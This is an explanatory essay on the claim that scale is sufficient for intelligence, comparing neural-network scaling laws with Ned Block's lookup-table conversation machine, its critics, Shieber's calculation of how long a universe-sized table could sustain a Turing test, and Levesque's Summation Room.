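# Lookup tables, unlimited size, and what it means to say that scale is sufficient for intelligence

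## What it means to say that scale is sufficient

The claim that scale is sufficient for intelligence is about how to build an intelligent machine. Its supporters hold that a neural network will become intelligent, without any further great invention, if its builders make it large enough and train it on enough data with enough computation. Some of the largest AI companies spend money as if this were true, though several prominent researchers think it is false.

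If size is unlimited, the claim that scale is sufficient for intelligence is almost trivially true, for a reason that has little to do with neural networks. A large enough lookup table, which stores one prepared output for each possible input and computes nothing else, would contain a good reply to every question of bounded length. The claim is informative only if one specifies the ability, the kind of machine, and how much of each resource the builder may use. "Intelligence" is too vague, so it is better to name a definite ability, such as adding two numbers or passing a given exam.

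### Networks, training and scaling laws

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome to other units. The weights, together with some constants that the units add to their sums, are the network's parameters. The news site Transformer calls them "numerical knobs" in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, announced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. For a given layout of units, the parameters determine everything the network does. A different list of 175 billion numbers in the same layout would give a different network, which might write verse or produce noise.

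Training is the search for a good list of parameters. It starts from random numbers, and nobody writes in the rules of grammar or arithmetic. For a language model, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. A number called the loss measures how bad the predictions were. The program then changes every parameter slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

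Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOP) used to train a model. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) gives GPT-3's training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations every second for a day, so the total is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its parameters, its data or its training compute. For the GPT-3 family Gwern uses

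loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. Put in 3,640 and the formula gives 1.73. The tiny exponent means that progress is steady and expensive. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 10 per cent, and halving the loss takes roughly 1.9 million times the compute. Gwern was struck by how predictable the curve was: it had held for several powers of ten beyond the models on which researchers first fitted it.

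A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but it doesn't predict whether the model can pass exams. Gwern asked what new abilities a further large drop in loss would bring and answered "I don't know", then asked whether anyone knew and answered "Not that I know of."

### The scaling hypothesis

GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as its predecessor GPT-2 and much the same design, yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had trained it to do. Gwern drew what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis from this result. It holds that once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally", because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on many varied tasks at once. He contrasts this with a weak version, which he ascribes to the laboratory DeepMind, in which researchers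 must still invent the parts of a mind one at a time, and each part scales once they have it.

The strong version needs some link between predicting text and being intelligent. Gwern's link is bits per character, roughly the number of yes-or-no answers a model still needs to identify the next letter. Random guessing needs 8. A model that uses only letter frequencies needs about 5, one that has also learned spelling and vocabulary needs 3 or 4, and at around 2 the sentences begin to make sense. People need about 0.7. The remaining gap between a good model and a person is small in bits but contains nearly everything interesting. Getting "he" and "she" right saves less than 0.02 bits per character, and remembering ten sentences later that someone in the story is dead saves far less. Gwern reasons that a model that closed the gap completely would have to handle all of this, and that it would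 then be hard to say what understanding it lacked.

That conditional is persuasive, but it doesn't show whether any real training run closes the gap. Gwern admits that the argument had never convinced him before GPT-3 because it felt "too much like a magic trick".

People often cite Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) alongside Gwern. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward and trial), reviewed seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their systems, which helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computation later overtook those systems. The chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton's explanation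 is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so any method that can use more of it eventually wins. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

Sutton's claim is weaker than the scaling hypothesis. He ranks methods against each other but doesn't say how much computation would be enough for anything, and the best method we have could still not be good enough. He also leaves inventors plenty to do, since somebody has to come up with the general methods.

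### Three claims in one slogan

"Scale is sufficient" can mean at least three things. Fix an ability and a family of networks that come in every size.

- **Sufficiency in principle:** there is some size, and some setting of the parameters at that size, at which the network has the ability.
- **Sufficiency by training:** there is some size at which a stated training method, with as much data and compute as it calls for, arrives at such a setting.
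- **Sufficiency within a budget:** the stated method arrives at such a setting while using no more than a stated amount of parameters, data and compute.

Each claim in the list implies the one above it. If a method succeeds within a budget, it also succeeds when no budget is imposed. If it succeeds, it has ended at some setting of the parameters, so that setting exists.

Sufficiency in principle does not imply sufficiency by training, and sufficiency by training does not imply sufficiency within a budget. An example is the ability to state the ten-digit combination of a safe, which the owner has never written down. Sufficiency in principle holds because some small network outputs exactly those digits when asked. Sufficiency by training fails for a language model trained on all the public text in the world. The combination appears nowhere in that text, so making the model larger doesn't help,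 and its guess has a one in ten billion chance of being right. A machine that tries every combination on the door and stores the one that works is certain to succeed, but at ten seconds a try it could take some 3,200 years. For an owner who can wait only a week, that method is sufficient by training but not within the budget.

Gwern lists doubts about text prediction that fall under these same headings. Present models might be the wrong kind and level off at poor performance, in which case training would fail at every size. Or success might require more text than exists, or models larger by "100 orders of magnitude", in which case training would work in principle, but nobody could ever do it. He points out that computer science already has algorithms that solve AI "in some theoretical sense" but need computers bigger than the universe.

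The claims also differ in what could refute them. If a laboratory trains a network with a trillion parameters and it fails the exam, sufficiency in principle could still be true, because training may have missed a better setting of the parameters. Sufficiency by training could also still be true, because ten trillion parameters might be enough. A defender of either claim can always propose a larger model, so only a proof could refute them, such as the one the missing combination provides. An experiment can refute sufficiency within a budget. If the exam, the method and the budget are fixed beforehand, and the model fails the exam once the budget is spent, the claim is false.

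### Where the present dispute lies

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the clearest current supporter. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had held the same scaling hypothesis since 2017 and had named it the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In his view, clever techniques matter little, and seven things matter a lot: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two conditions that keep the computation numerically stable.

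Even the boldest version of the claim involves more than size. Amodei notes that models trained on a narrow range of text, such as fan fiction, generalized poorly, and that they began to generalize when developers trained them on a broad range of text from the internet. He puts the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 per cent, with a little doubt about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Because his forecast has a deadline, it amounts to a claim that scale is sufficient within a loose budget, which is whatever the industry can buy by then.

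Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who now runs AMI Labs, disagrees. In Paris on 16 September 2026, he said large language models were not a viable path to systems with human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). In an earlier version of his argument, reported by the Chinese site IT之家 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, he concludes that text alone will never get a machine to human level. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (a token is about a word) of about three bytes each, which he rounds to 100 terabytes and takes to be nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has received about the same amount of data through the eyes, at about two megabytes a second over 16,000 waking hours.

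The sum doesn't establish that conclusion by itself, because it counts raw bytes, and successive moments of vision repeat each other far more than successive sentences do. LeCun's stronger point is that text may leave out much of what a child learns about the physical world, as it left out the combination of the safe. If so, training on text fails at any size. His alternative is also a neural network that learns from data, so he presumably doesn't dispute sufficiency in principle. Both men have a financial stake in the answer. Amodei sells language models, and LeCun's AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build something else (Brown University, 2026).

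Surprisingly, Sutton explicitly rejects sufficiency by training. According to Patel's summary in *Richard Sutton*, after a 2025 interview, Sutton holds that language models can't learn on the job, so some new architecture will be necessary "no matter how much we scale". Anna Rogers (2026) quotes him as saying that language models use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", which makes them a doubtful example of his own lesson.

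According to Transformer, there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working any time soon. This favours the view that scale is sufficient, but it leaves open whether continued improvement would reach a given ability before the money or the data runs out.

### A table that is sufficient for its task

Sufficiency in principle is so easy to achieve that none of these people needs to argue about it. Here is a complete machine for adding two one-digit numbers.

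| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| **4** | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| **5** | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
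| **6** | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| **7** | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| **8** | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| **9** | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |

An addition table for single digits has 100 entries, and the entry in row 7, column 8 is 15. Every entry is correct, so the table is sufficient for its task. But it has no row for 17, so it can't be used to find 17 + 8. Its perfect record on small sums is no evidence that it can do larger ones.

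A lookup table for addition can handle longer numbers if it is made bigger. It needs 10,000 entries to cover all pairs of numbers with up to two digits, a million for up to three digits, and 10²ⁿ for up to n digits. However long the numbers are, a large enough table can cover them, but no finite table covers numbers of every length. This is why claims of sufficiency in principle come with a bound on the input. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a similar table that stores conversations instead of sums.

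Children learn a table of one-digit sums and a rule for carrying. With these they can add two ten-digit numbers using one lookup per column, whereas a full table of ten-digit sums would need 10²⁰ entries. The one-digit table and the rule together form a program far smaller than the list of all the answers it can give.

Gwern uses addition to explain how scale might push a network from memorizing to a general method. He guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of adding would take, which is enough for the two-digit table but not the three-digit one. A network that sees only a few sums will therefore memorize them. A network that sees sums of every length across an internet's worth of text can't store them all, and at some point learning to add becomes the most compact way to predict them. This is a proposal about what training does in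 practice, and it doesn't follow from the three claims.

### Exponential and polynomial growth

The table outgrows the carrying rule so quickly because the resources it needs grow exponentially with the input length n, while those the rule needs grow polynomially. A quantity grows polynomially if it rises no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It grows exponentially if each added step multiplies it by a fixed number, as each added digit multiplies the size of the table of sums by 100. Exponential growth comes up whenever a task involves a series of choices, because b options at each of n steps give bⁿ possible cases. This pattern is called combinatorial explosion.

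| n | n³ | 2ⁿ | 10ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 10 billion |
| 20 | 8,000 | about 1 million | 10²⁰ |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 10⁵⁰ |
| 100 | 1 million | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ |

At n = 10, n³ and 2ⁿ are almost equal. A computer that gets through a billion cases a second would need about 13 days for 2ⁿ cases at n = 50, and some 40 trillion years at n = 100. It would get through n³ cases at n = 100 in a thousandth of a second.

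Faster computers barely help with tasks whose running time grows exponentially with their length. If running time grows as n³, where n is the number of steps in the task, a computer that is a thousand times faster can complete a task ten times as long in the same time. If it grows as 2ⁿ, the task can be about ten steps longer, and if it grows as 10ⁿ, three steps longer.

Whether a requirement grows polynomially or exponentially is only a first guide to whether a system is practical to build. Exponential growth is manageable while n is small, as the 100 sums above show. Polynomial growth can still be impractical if the power is high, as in the scaling law for GPT-3. The compute needed to reach a given loss grows as roughly the 21st power of 1/loss, so halving the loss takes nearly two million times as much compute.

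## Block's conversation machine and what it was meant to prove

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a machine that could hold any typed conversation of up to an hour by looking up every reply. Philosophers later nicknamed it Blockhead. Block meant it as a clear case of a system that behaves intelligently without being intelligent, which would show that intelligent behaviour, however thorough, doesn't guarantee intelligence.

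Block started from the Turing test. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, both out of sight, and the computer does well if the judge often can't tell which is which. In Block's version the conversation lasts a fixed time, such as an hour.

In 1956, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, mentioned the idea that a table of stored replies might pass the Turing test. They concluded that a definition of thinking must include "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses" (quoted in McDermott 2013, *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*). Block later developed their brief mention of the table into a full argument.

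### The definition Block wanted to refute

Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being more intelligent than someone else. His opponents are behaviourists, who hold that to have a mind is to behave, or be ready to behave, in certain ways. A behaviourist can use the Turing test to define intelligence, so that a thing is intelligent if it would pass.

Block thought this definition was too easy to refute, so he improved it before attacking it. Its most obvious fault was its reliance on a judge, who can be fooled. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords. A user who typed "My father is afraid of everybody" might get back "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Judges can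 also reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like. Block therefore replaced the judge's verdict with a requirement that the replies be sensible. He doubted that anyone could define "sensible" without already assuming what intelligence is, but he granted the behaviourists the term for the sake of argument.

Block also replaced the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so. An intelligent person who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid is not disposed to reply sensibly, but still has the capacity. The improved definition, which he calls the neo-Turing Test conception, is that conversational intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

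This version avoids the usual objections to behaviourism. A good actor can fake pain, so pain can't just be pain behaviour. But it is hard to see how anyone could perfectly fake intelligent answers to every possible question without being intelligent. Block's machine is meant to be an example of something that does.

### How the machine works

Block starts with every sequence of sentences that a person could type in an hour or less. This set is finite because the number of words and the typing time are both limited. A very large team of programmers goes through the sequences and keeps those that read as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. Block calls these sensible strings. The standard is loose enough that nonsense counts as a sensible reply to "Let's see you talk nonsense".

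To make the replies convincing, the programmers imagine one particular person giving them. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has brought her to a teletype to answer silly questions. The team records all the sensible strings on tape.

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
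4. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence.

It carries on like this until the hour is up.

Block also gives a version in which the programmers arrange the conversations as a tree. At the top, the tree has one branch for each thing the judge might type first. Each branch holds a single reply, and below that reply the tree divides again for each thing the judge might type next. The machine follows the branch that matches what the judge types and prints the reply there. If the judge could choose among only three remarks and spoke three times, the programmers would have to write 3 replies for the first turn, 9 for the second and 27 for the third, or 39 in all.

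Because each branch has one reply, two judges who type the same words will get the same conversation, so McDermott points out that judges mustn't compare notes. He also notes that Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a judge could detect a machine that printed both answers at the same speed. The table must therefore store a time for every character of every reply. The programmers can deal with anything else the judge might notice in the same way, by storing more in the table.

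Block's verdict is that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". All the intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers.

### From typed text to a whole robot

Block extends the table from typed conversation to everything a person does. This answers a behaviourist who accepts his argument about typed conversation but still holds that a thing that walked, cooked and recognized its friends must be intelligent. The extension requires only that the number of possible inputs in a given time be finite, as it is for typed text.

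Light and sound seem to vary continuously, which would make the number of possible inputs infinite. Block first answers that very fine differences have no effect. If a layer over all your sense organs rounded each signal to enough decimal places, your thoughts and behaviour would stay the same, and the number of possible signals would be finite.

He relies more on a second answer, about the concept of intelligence. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. If they were otherwise like us, nobody would call them unintelligent because of their eyes. A picture with a fixed number of dots can take only finitely many forms, so a film of fixed length can too. Programmers could in principle list every film and store a body movement for each, and a robot controlled by that list would act in every situation as an intelligent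 being would.

The numbers involved are very large but finite, which is all Block's argument requires of them. A picture of 100 by 100 dots, each black or white, can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰¹⁰. One second of such pictures, at 24 a second, can take about 10⁷²⁰⁰⁰.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. If the behaviourist definition is right, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to every sequence of remarks is intelligent.
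2. A machine that looks up its replies in a complete table could have that capacity.
3. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
4. So the capacity is not enough for intelligence, and the definition is wrong.
5. A person and a machine could therefore have the same capacities while only the person was intelligent, so whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

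Block calls the last of these claims psychologism.

One objection to step 2 is that the table covers only an hour, while the definition has no time limit. Block replies that a definition requiring unlimited conversation would exclude people too, since few could keep up a conversation for ninety years and none for five hundred.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Block supports it with the story of a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, and so appears to play brilliantly against both. Once we learn how he does it, we can't infer anything about his ability from the games. In the same way, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the tape.

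Block says that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, whatever its makers contributed, just as children have intelligence apart from their parents'. He adds in a footnote that the conversation machine would be just as unintelligent if its tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers involved, because its processing would still be "of the most elementary sort".

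Block doesn't say how much processing is enough. He writes that intelligence requires a certain "richness" in the processing, and that he wishes he could say more about what that is. He compares himself to someone who refutes a definition of life by pointing out that it makes paper clips alive, and who doesn't need a better definition to do so. That is fair, but psychologism in this form rules out only one way of producing behaviour. It doesn't favour brains over computers, and Block insists that Martians with quite different mental machinery could be as intelligent as we are.

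### The size objection

Block considers the objection that combinatorial explosion makes the machine impossible, and estimates the number of possible strings. The psychologist George Miller had put the number of grammatical twenty-word English sentences at about 10³⁰. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's test would take perhaps 100 sentences, so the number of possible strings is 10¹⁵ to the 100th power, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

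This figure is too high for the machine as described, because it counts every run of 100 meaningful sentences, including those in which Aunt Bertha's replies have nothing to do with the questions. With one reply per branch, only the judge's 50 sentences multiply, which gives about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. But real judges don't have to stick to twenty-word sentences. McDermott lets them type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly words from a list of the 10,000 most common, and finds some 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs at every turn. His figures give more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ conversations over fifty turns. Others, such as Stuart Shieber and Hector Levesque, make different assumptions, but the table is too large to build under any of them.

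Block's main reply is that the machine's size doesn't matter. His argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction. It needn't be affordable or even consistent with the laws of physics. The behaviourist definition is a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in every possible case. If someone defined a bachelor as a man who lives alone, the possibility of a married man who lived alone would refute the definition, even if no such man existed.

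A behaviourist could instead defend the definition as a law of psychology, which only has to hold given the way the world works. Block replies that a giant table would break laws of physics rather than psychology, namely those that limit how much information fits into a space and how fast it can travel. A universe with room for the table could have exactly the same laws of human psychology, and there the table would behave intelligently without being intelligent.

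Block also suggests that the machine might be physically possible after all. If matter is infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, there is no limit to what a given volume can store, and the tapes could fit inside a human head. Creatures the size of electrons could do the recording. Less speculatively, he suggests limiting the test to Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words. Even if this cut the number of meaningful sentences from 10¹⁵ to a million, the judge's 50 sentences would still give 10³⁰⁰ branches.

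Block's last and most interesting suggestion is a hybrid machine, with a fairly small number of trees plus tricks like those in Weizenbaum's program. People misread questions, get bored, wander off the subject and complain about the test, so a machine that only has to do as well as a person may do the same. Block concedes that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion, but thinks they might postpone it long enough for an ordinary conversation.

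McDermott objects that these tricks would undermine the argument. If a judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to repeat it, a pure table needs a separate copy of the rest of the conversation for every possible name. A programmer can avoid the copies by storing the name in one place and printing it when needed. But that is ordinary programming, and a programmer who kept saving space until the machine was small enough to exist would have to deal with grammar, meaning and how conversations change topic. The result would be a serious piece of AI research, and it would no longer be obvious that the program had only the intelligence of a toaster.

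This seems right, and it is awkward for Block. Almost everyone agrees that the complete table is unintelligent, but nobody could build it. A buildable version would have to be so different that our confident judgement about the table wouldn't apply to it. His argument against the definition still works, because it only requires the machine to be logically possible, but it gives us no reason to expect a real machine to pass an hour's test by simple tricks.

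### Replies to Block

McDermott also attacks the claim that the complete table is unintelligent. He asks how the table could have come to exist without the army of programmers. Suppose cognitive science succeeds and somebody writes a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind. The program reads a remark, works out a reply from what it remembers and believes, updates its memory and waits for the next remark. Anyone who thinks minds are computational should grant that this program is intelligent, or at least has beliefs and memories.

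An optimizer of the kind programmers use to make software run faster could turn the program into Block's table. There are finitely many things the judge can type first, so the optimizer can work out in advance what the program would reply to each of them and how its memory would change. It replaces the instruction "work out a reply" with a long list of the form "if the judge types this, print that". It then does the same for the second remark, under each possible first remark, and so on until the hour runs out. The lists then include every effect the memory could have had on a reply, so the optimizer can delete the memory and leave only the table.

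No single step changes what the program does, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the intelligence could have disappeared. He concludes that nobody can dismiss out of hand the idea that the table is intelligent. If it is, the premise of Block's argument that seemed most obvious is false.

The weak point is that small steps can add up to a large difference, even if no single step makes it. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time ends up bald. Block's defenders can also say that all the thinking takes place while the table is being built, because the optimizer has to run the model of Aunt Bertha's mind on every possible remark to fill in the lists. Afterwards the machine plays back the results, much as a recording plays back a lecture. McDermott has shown that the table could have an intelligent origin without any programmers imagining the conversations. He and Block disagree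 about whether such an origin makes the finished table intelligent, and McDermott's argument doesn't settle that question.

Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees with Block that the machine is unintelligent, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. On his view, the example supports some form of behaviourism. His argument requires a difference between the machine's behaviour and an intelligent speaker's, and some are easy to suggest. The machine can't continue the conversation after its hour is over, and it can't do anything with its words except print them. Block would naturally reply by enlarging the table until it covers the missing behaviour, as he did with the robot. To resist this, a behaviourist needs a difference that no finite table could remove. The ability to converse without limit doesn't qualify, because people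 don't have it either.

Another reply does not dispute Block's logic but denies that it applies to Turing. Copeland and Proudfoot (2009), in *Turing's test*, hold that Turing never offered a definition of thinking. In a passage that McDermott quotes, they write that he claimed only that, "in the actual world", a machine that does well in the game thinks. Block's table is too big to exist in the actual world, so it is not a counterexample to that claim.

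There is good evidence for this reading, since Turing said in a 1952 radio discussion that he didn't want to define thinking. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, adds that Jack Copeland found a reply to the lookup-table objection in the same broadcast. Turing's remarks there suggest that nobody could build such a machine, given the limits on storage, and that it would take years to answer a question if somebody did. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, still gives the machine's impossibility in the actual world as a reply to the objection.

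If Copeland and Proudfoot are right, Block refuted a behaviourist definition that others had drawn from the Turing test, and the test itself remains good evidence of thought. When a real machine passes a long and searching version of the test, we can rule out that it is using a complete table, because such a table would be too large to build.

### What changes when the question is about scale

Block asked whether a system that behaves intelligently must be intelligent. The claim that scale is sufficient raises an earlier question: whether making a system larger will produce the behaviour at all. On this question, his machine supports the claim. It has no clever design and understands nothing, yet it can hold an hour's conversation on any subject using a very simple search procedure and an enormous store. If the ability in question is conversation, Block has shown that scale is sufficient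 in principle.

The forecast of what a larger network will do can be right even if Block is right that the result wouldn't be real intelligence. A company that expects the network to write software or pass a medical exam will be satisfied if it does those things, whether or not a philosopher would call its processing intelligent.

Block could set aside the objection about the machine's 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings because he was attacking a definition, and a definition must hold in every possible case. Someone who predicts what a larger system will do is talking about systems that people might build, so the size objection matters. If they answer it as Block did, by saying that logical possibility is enough, they can claim only that scale is sufficient in principle. That is true of every ability a finite table could cover, and it gives nobody a reason to spend money on larger models.

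Block also assumes that somebody has filled in the table. In his story a team of clever people writes the replies, and in McDermott's a finished model of a mind supplies them. Either way, the intelligence needed to write the replies exists before the table does, and making an empty table larger doesn't help to fill it. So the machine is no evidence that training would ever produce the behaviour, even with unlimited size.

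There is also far too little training text to fill such a table. The 30 trillion tokens at the top of LeCun's estimate make at most about 1.5 trillion sentences of twenty words. Block guessed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of that length, over 600 times as many, and each is a possible opening remark. By the judge's second remark, the table needs 10³⁰ entries. The guess is arbitrary, and real judges say common things far more often than strange ones, so a model could partly succeed by storing replies to common remarks. But a model that can handle remarks nobody has made before can't be finding the whole conversation in its training text. It must be somehow combining what it has stored, as Block's hybrid would, or using more general methods.

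## How big the table would be, and what the universe can hold

Block's table for an hour's conversation is far too large to build, though a table for a single greeting would fit on a card. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has twice calculated the longest conversation a table could handle if it filled the universe. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he called this the critical Turing test length and put it at less than a minute. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he shortened it by allowing for the time that signals take to travel.

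### Shieber's critical length

The calculation compares how much a store can hold with how much a judge might say. If each unit of volume can hold D bits, a sphere of radius r can hold (4π/3)Dr³ bits, so doubling the radius gives eight times the storage.

What the judge might say grows much faster. If speech carries R bits of information a second, then t seconds of it carry Rt bits, and the judge could have said any of 2^(Rt) different things. The table needs an entry for each of them, and an entry takes up at least one bit. Setting the two quantities equal and solving for t gives the longest test the store can support:

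t = log₂((4π/3)Dr³) / R

Shieber chooses generous values for the storage. Physicists expect that picking out details smaller than the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, would need so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. He therefore allows one bit for every cube with sides of that length. For r he takes half the distance light has travelled since the Big Bang, or 6.9 billion light years. For R he assumes English carries about one bit per letter, with five letters to a word and 200 words a minute, which comes to 16.7 bits a second.

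A store of that size holds about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits, which is roughly 2⁶¹⁰. The judge uses up 610 bits in 36.6 seconds.

Most of this store would be useless because it is billions of light years from the judge. The judge's words have to reach the right entry, and the reply has to come back, before the test is over. A larger store holds more entries but takes longer to consult. If the signal makes one round trip, taking half the test each way, the largest usable store has a radius of 13.5 light seconds, which is about four million kilometres, or ten times the distance to the Moon. It supports a test of 26.9 seconds. This version of the limit doesn't depend on the age of the universe.

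| Store | Longest test |
|---|---|
| Shieber's universe, one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| The same, with ten times the radius | 37.2 seconds |
| Largest store that allows one round trip | 26.9 seconds |
| Sphere the size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| Sphere one mile in radius | 23.1 seconds |
| Sphere one mile in radius, a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The last row replaces the Planck-scale density with one that engineers might conceivably reach. At that density, a ball of solid memory two miles across would run out after about 19 words. In a later blog post, *…“blockhead” argument…*, Shieber wrote that no memorizing machine could last more than "a few seconds", which fits this row better than the rows above.

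### Which assumptions matter

The radius and the density hardly affect the answer because it depends on their logarithms. A thousand times as much storage adds only ten bits to the 610, and the judge produces ten bits in 0.6 seconds. In 2007 Shieber considered the case where his estimate of the universe's capacity was too low by a thousand orders of magnitude. The table would then cover about 800 words, still less than five minutes of talk.

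An arithmetical error in Shieber's 2014 calculations illustrates the point. A metre contains about 6.2 × 10³⁴ Planck lengths, but he used 1.616 × 10³⁵, which changes the sign of the exponent in the Planck length (1.616 × 10⁻³⁵ metres) instead of taking the reciprocal. His store therefore holds almost 18 times as many bits as it should. Correcting the error reduces the 36.6 seconds by a quarter of a second.

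Changing the physical assumptions makes slightly more difference. Work on quantum gravity suggests that the information a region can hold is limited by its surface area, not its volume. Under that limit, the universe-sized store supports 24.5 seconds, and the store that allows a round trip supports 18.0 seconds.

Shieber also uses the surface limit against Block's suggestion of infinitely divisible matter. He argues that the limit holds however finely matter divides, and calls it a pure principle of physics, like relativity. That is too confident, since no experiment has confirmed the principle. But Block does need an assumption like infinite divisibility, because raising the density to a larger finite number would gain him very little.

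The rate R is outside the logarithm, so halving it doubles the length of the test. Turing's judges typed, and at 40 words a minute the 36.6 seconds become about three minutes. The machine's turns don't add to the size of the table if each branch holds a single reply. If the judge typed for half the time, the test could therefore last about six minutes, longer than the five-minute session Turing mentioned in 1950. The limit is safer stated in words, because the universe-sized store is full after about 120 words from the judge, however long they take to type.

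The table for an hour-long test would still not fit in the universe. A judge who types for 30 minutes of that hour at 40 words a minute produces 1,200 words, or 6,000 bits, so the table would need about 10¹⁸⁰⁶ entries. Block's figure was 10¹⁵⁰⁰. Both numbers exceed Shieber's estimate of what the universe can hold by more than 1,300 orders of magnitude.

### Levesque's Summation Room

Conversation is a messy example, because nobody can say exactly which replies are sensible. Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), makes the same comparison with addition, where every answer is either right or wrong. He was replying to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself in a room answering written questions in Chinese by following a book of instructions, without understanding Chinese. Levesque objects that whether Searle would understand Chinese depends on what is in the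 book.

Levesque's Summation Room contains a person who can't add. People pass in a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person must pass back the total. The first book, Book A, has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, then to the section given by the second, and continues this way until the twentieth number leads to the printed total. The person is not adding, and Levesque considers this uncontroversial.

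Book A needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, although each question fits on one page. Levesque assumes a universe of 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, far more than the usual estimate of about 10⁸⁰, and even then every atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ numbers. The universe in Shieber's estimate, which stores one bit in every Planck volume, would still be too small by a factor of more than 10¹⁶.

Book B is a pamphlet with four procedures:

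1. Look up the sum of two digits in a ten-by-ten table.
2. Add a single digit to a three-digit running total, using the first procedure three times.
3. Add up a column of twenty digits, using the second procedure once for each digit.
4. Start with the right-hand column and apply the third procedure. Write down the last digit of the result, carry the rest to the next column, and continue to the left.

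If the digits in the right-hand column add up to 97, for example, the person writes 7 and carries 9. The whole job takes 3 × 20 × 10 = 600 lookups in a table of 100 entries, while with Book A it takes one lookup in a table of 10²⁰⁰ entries.

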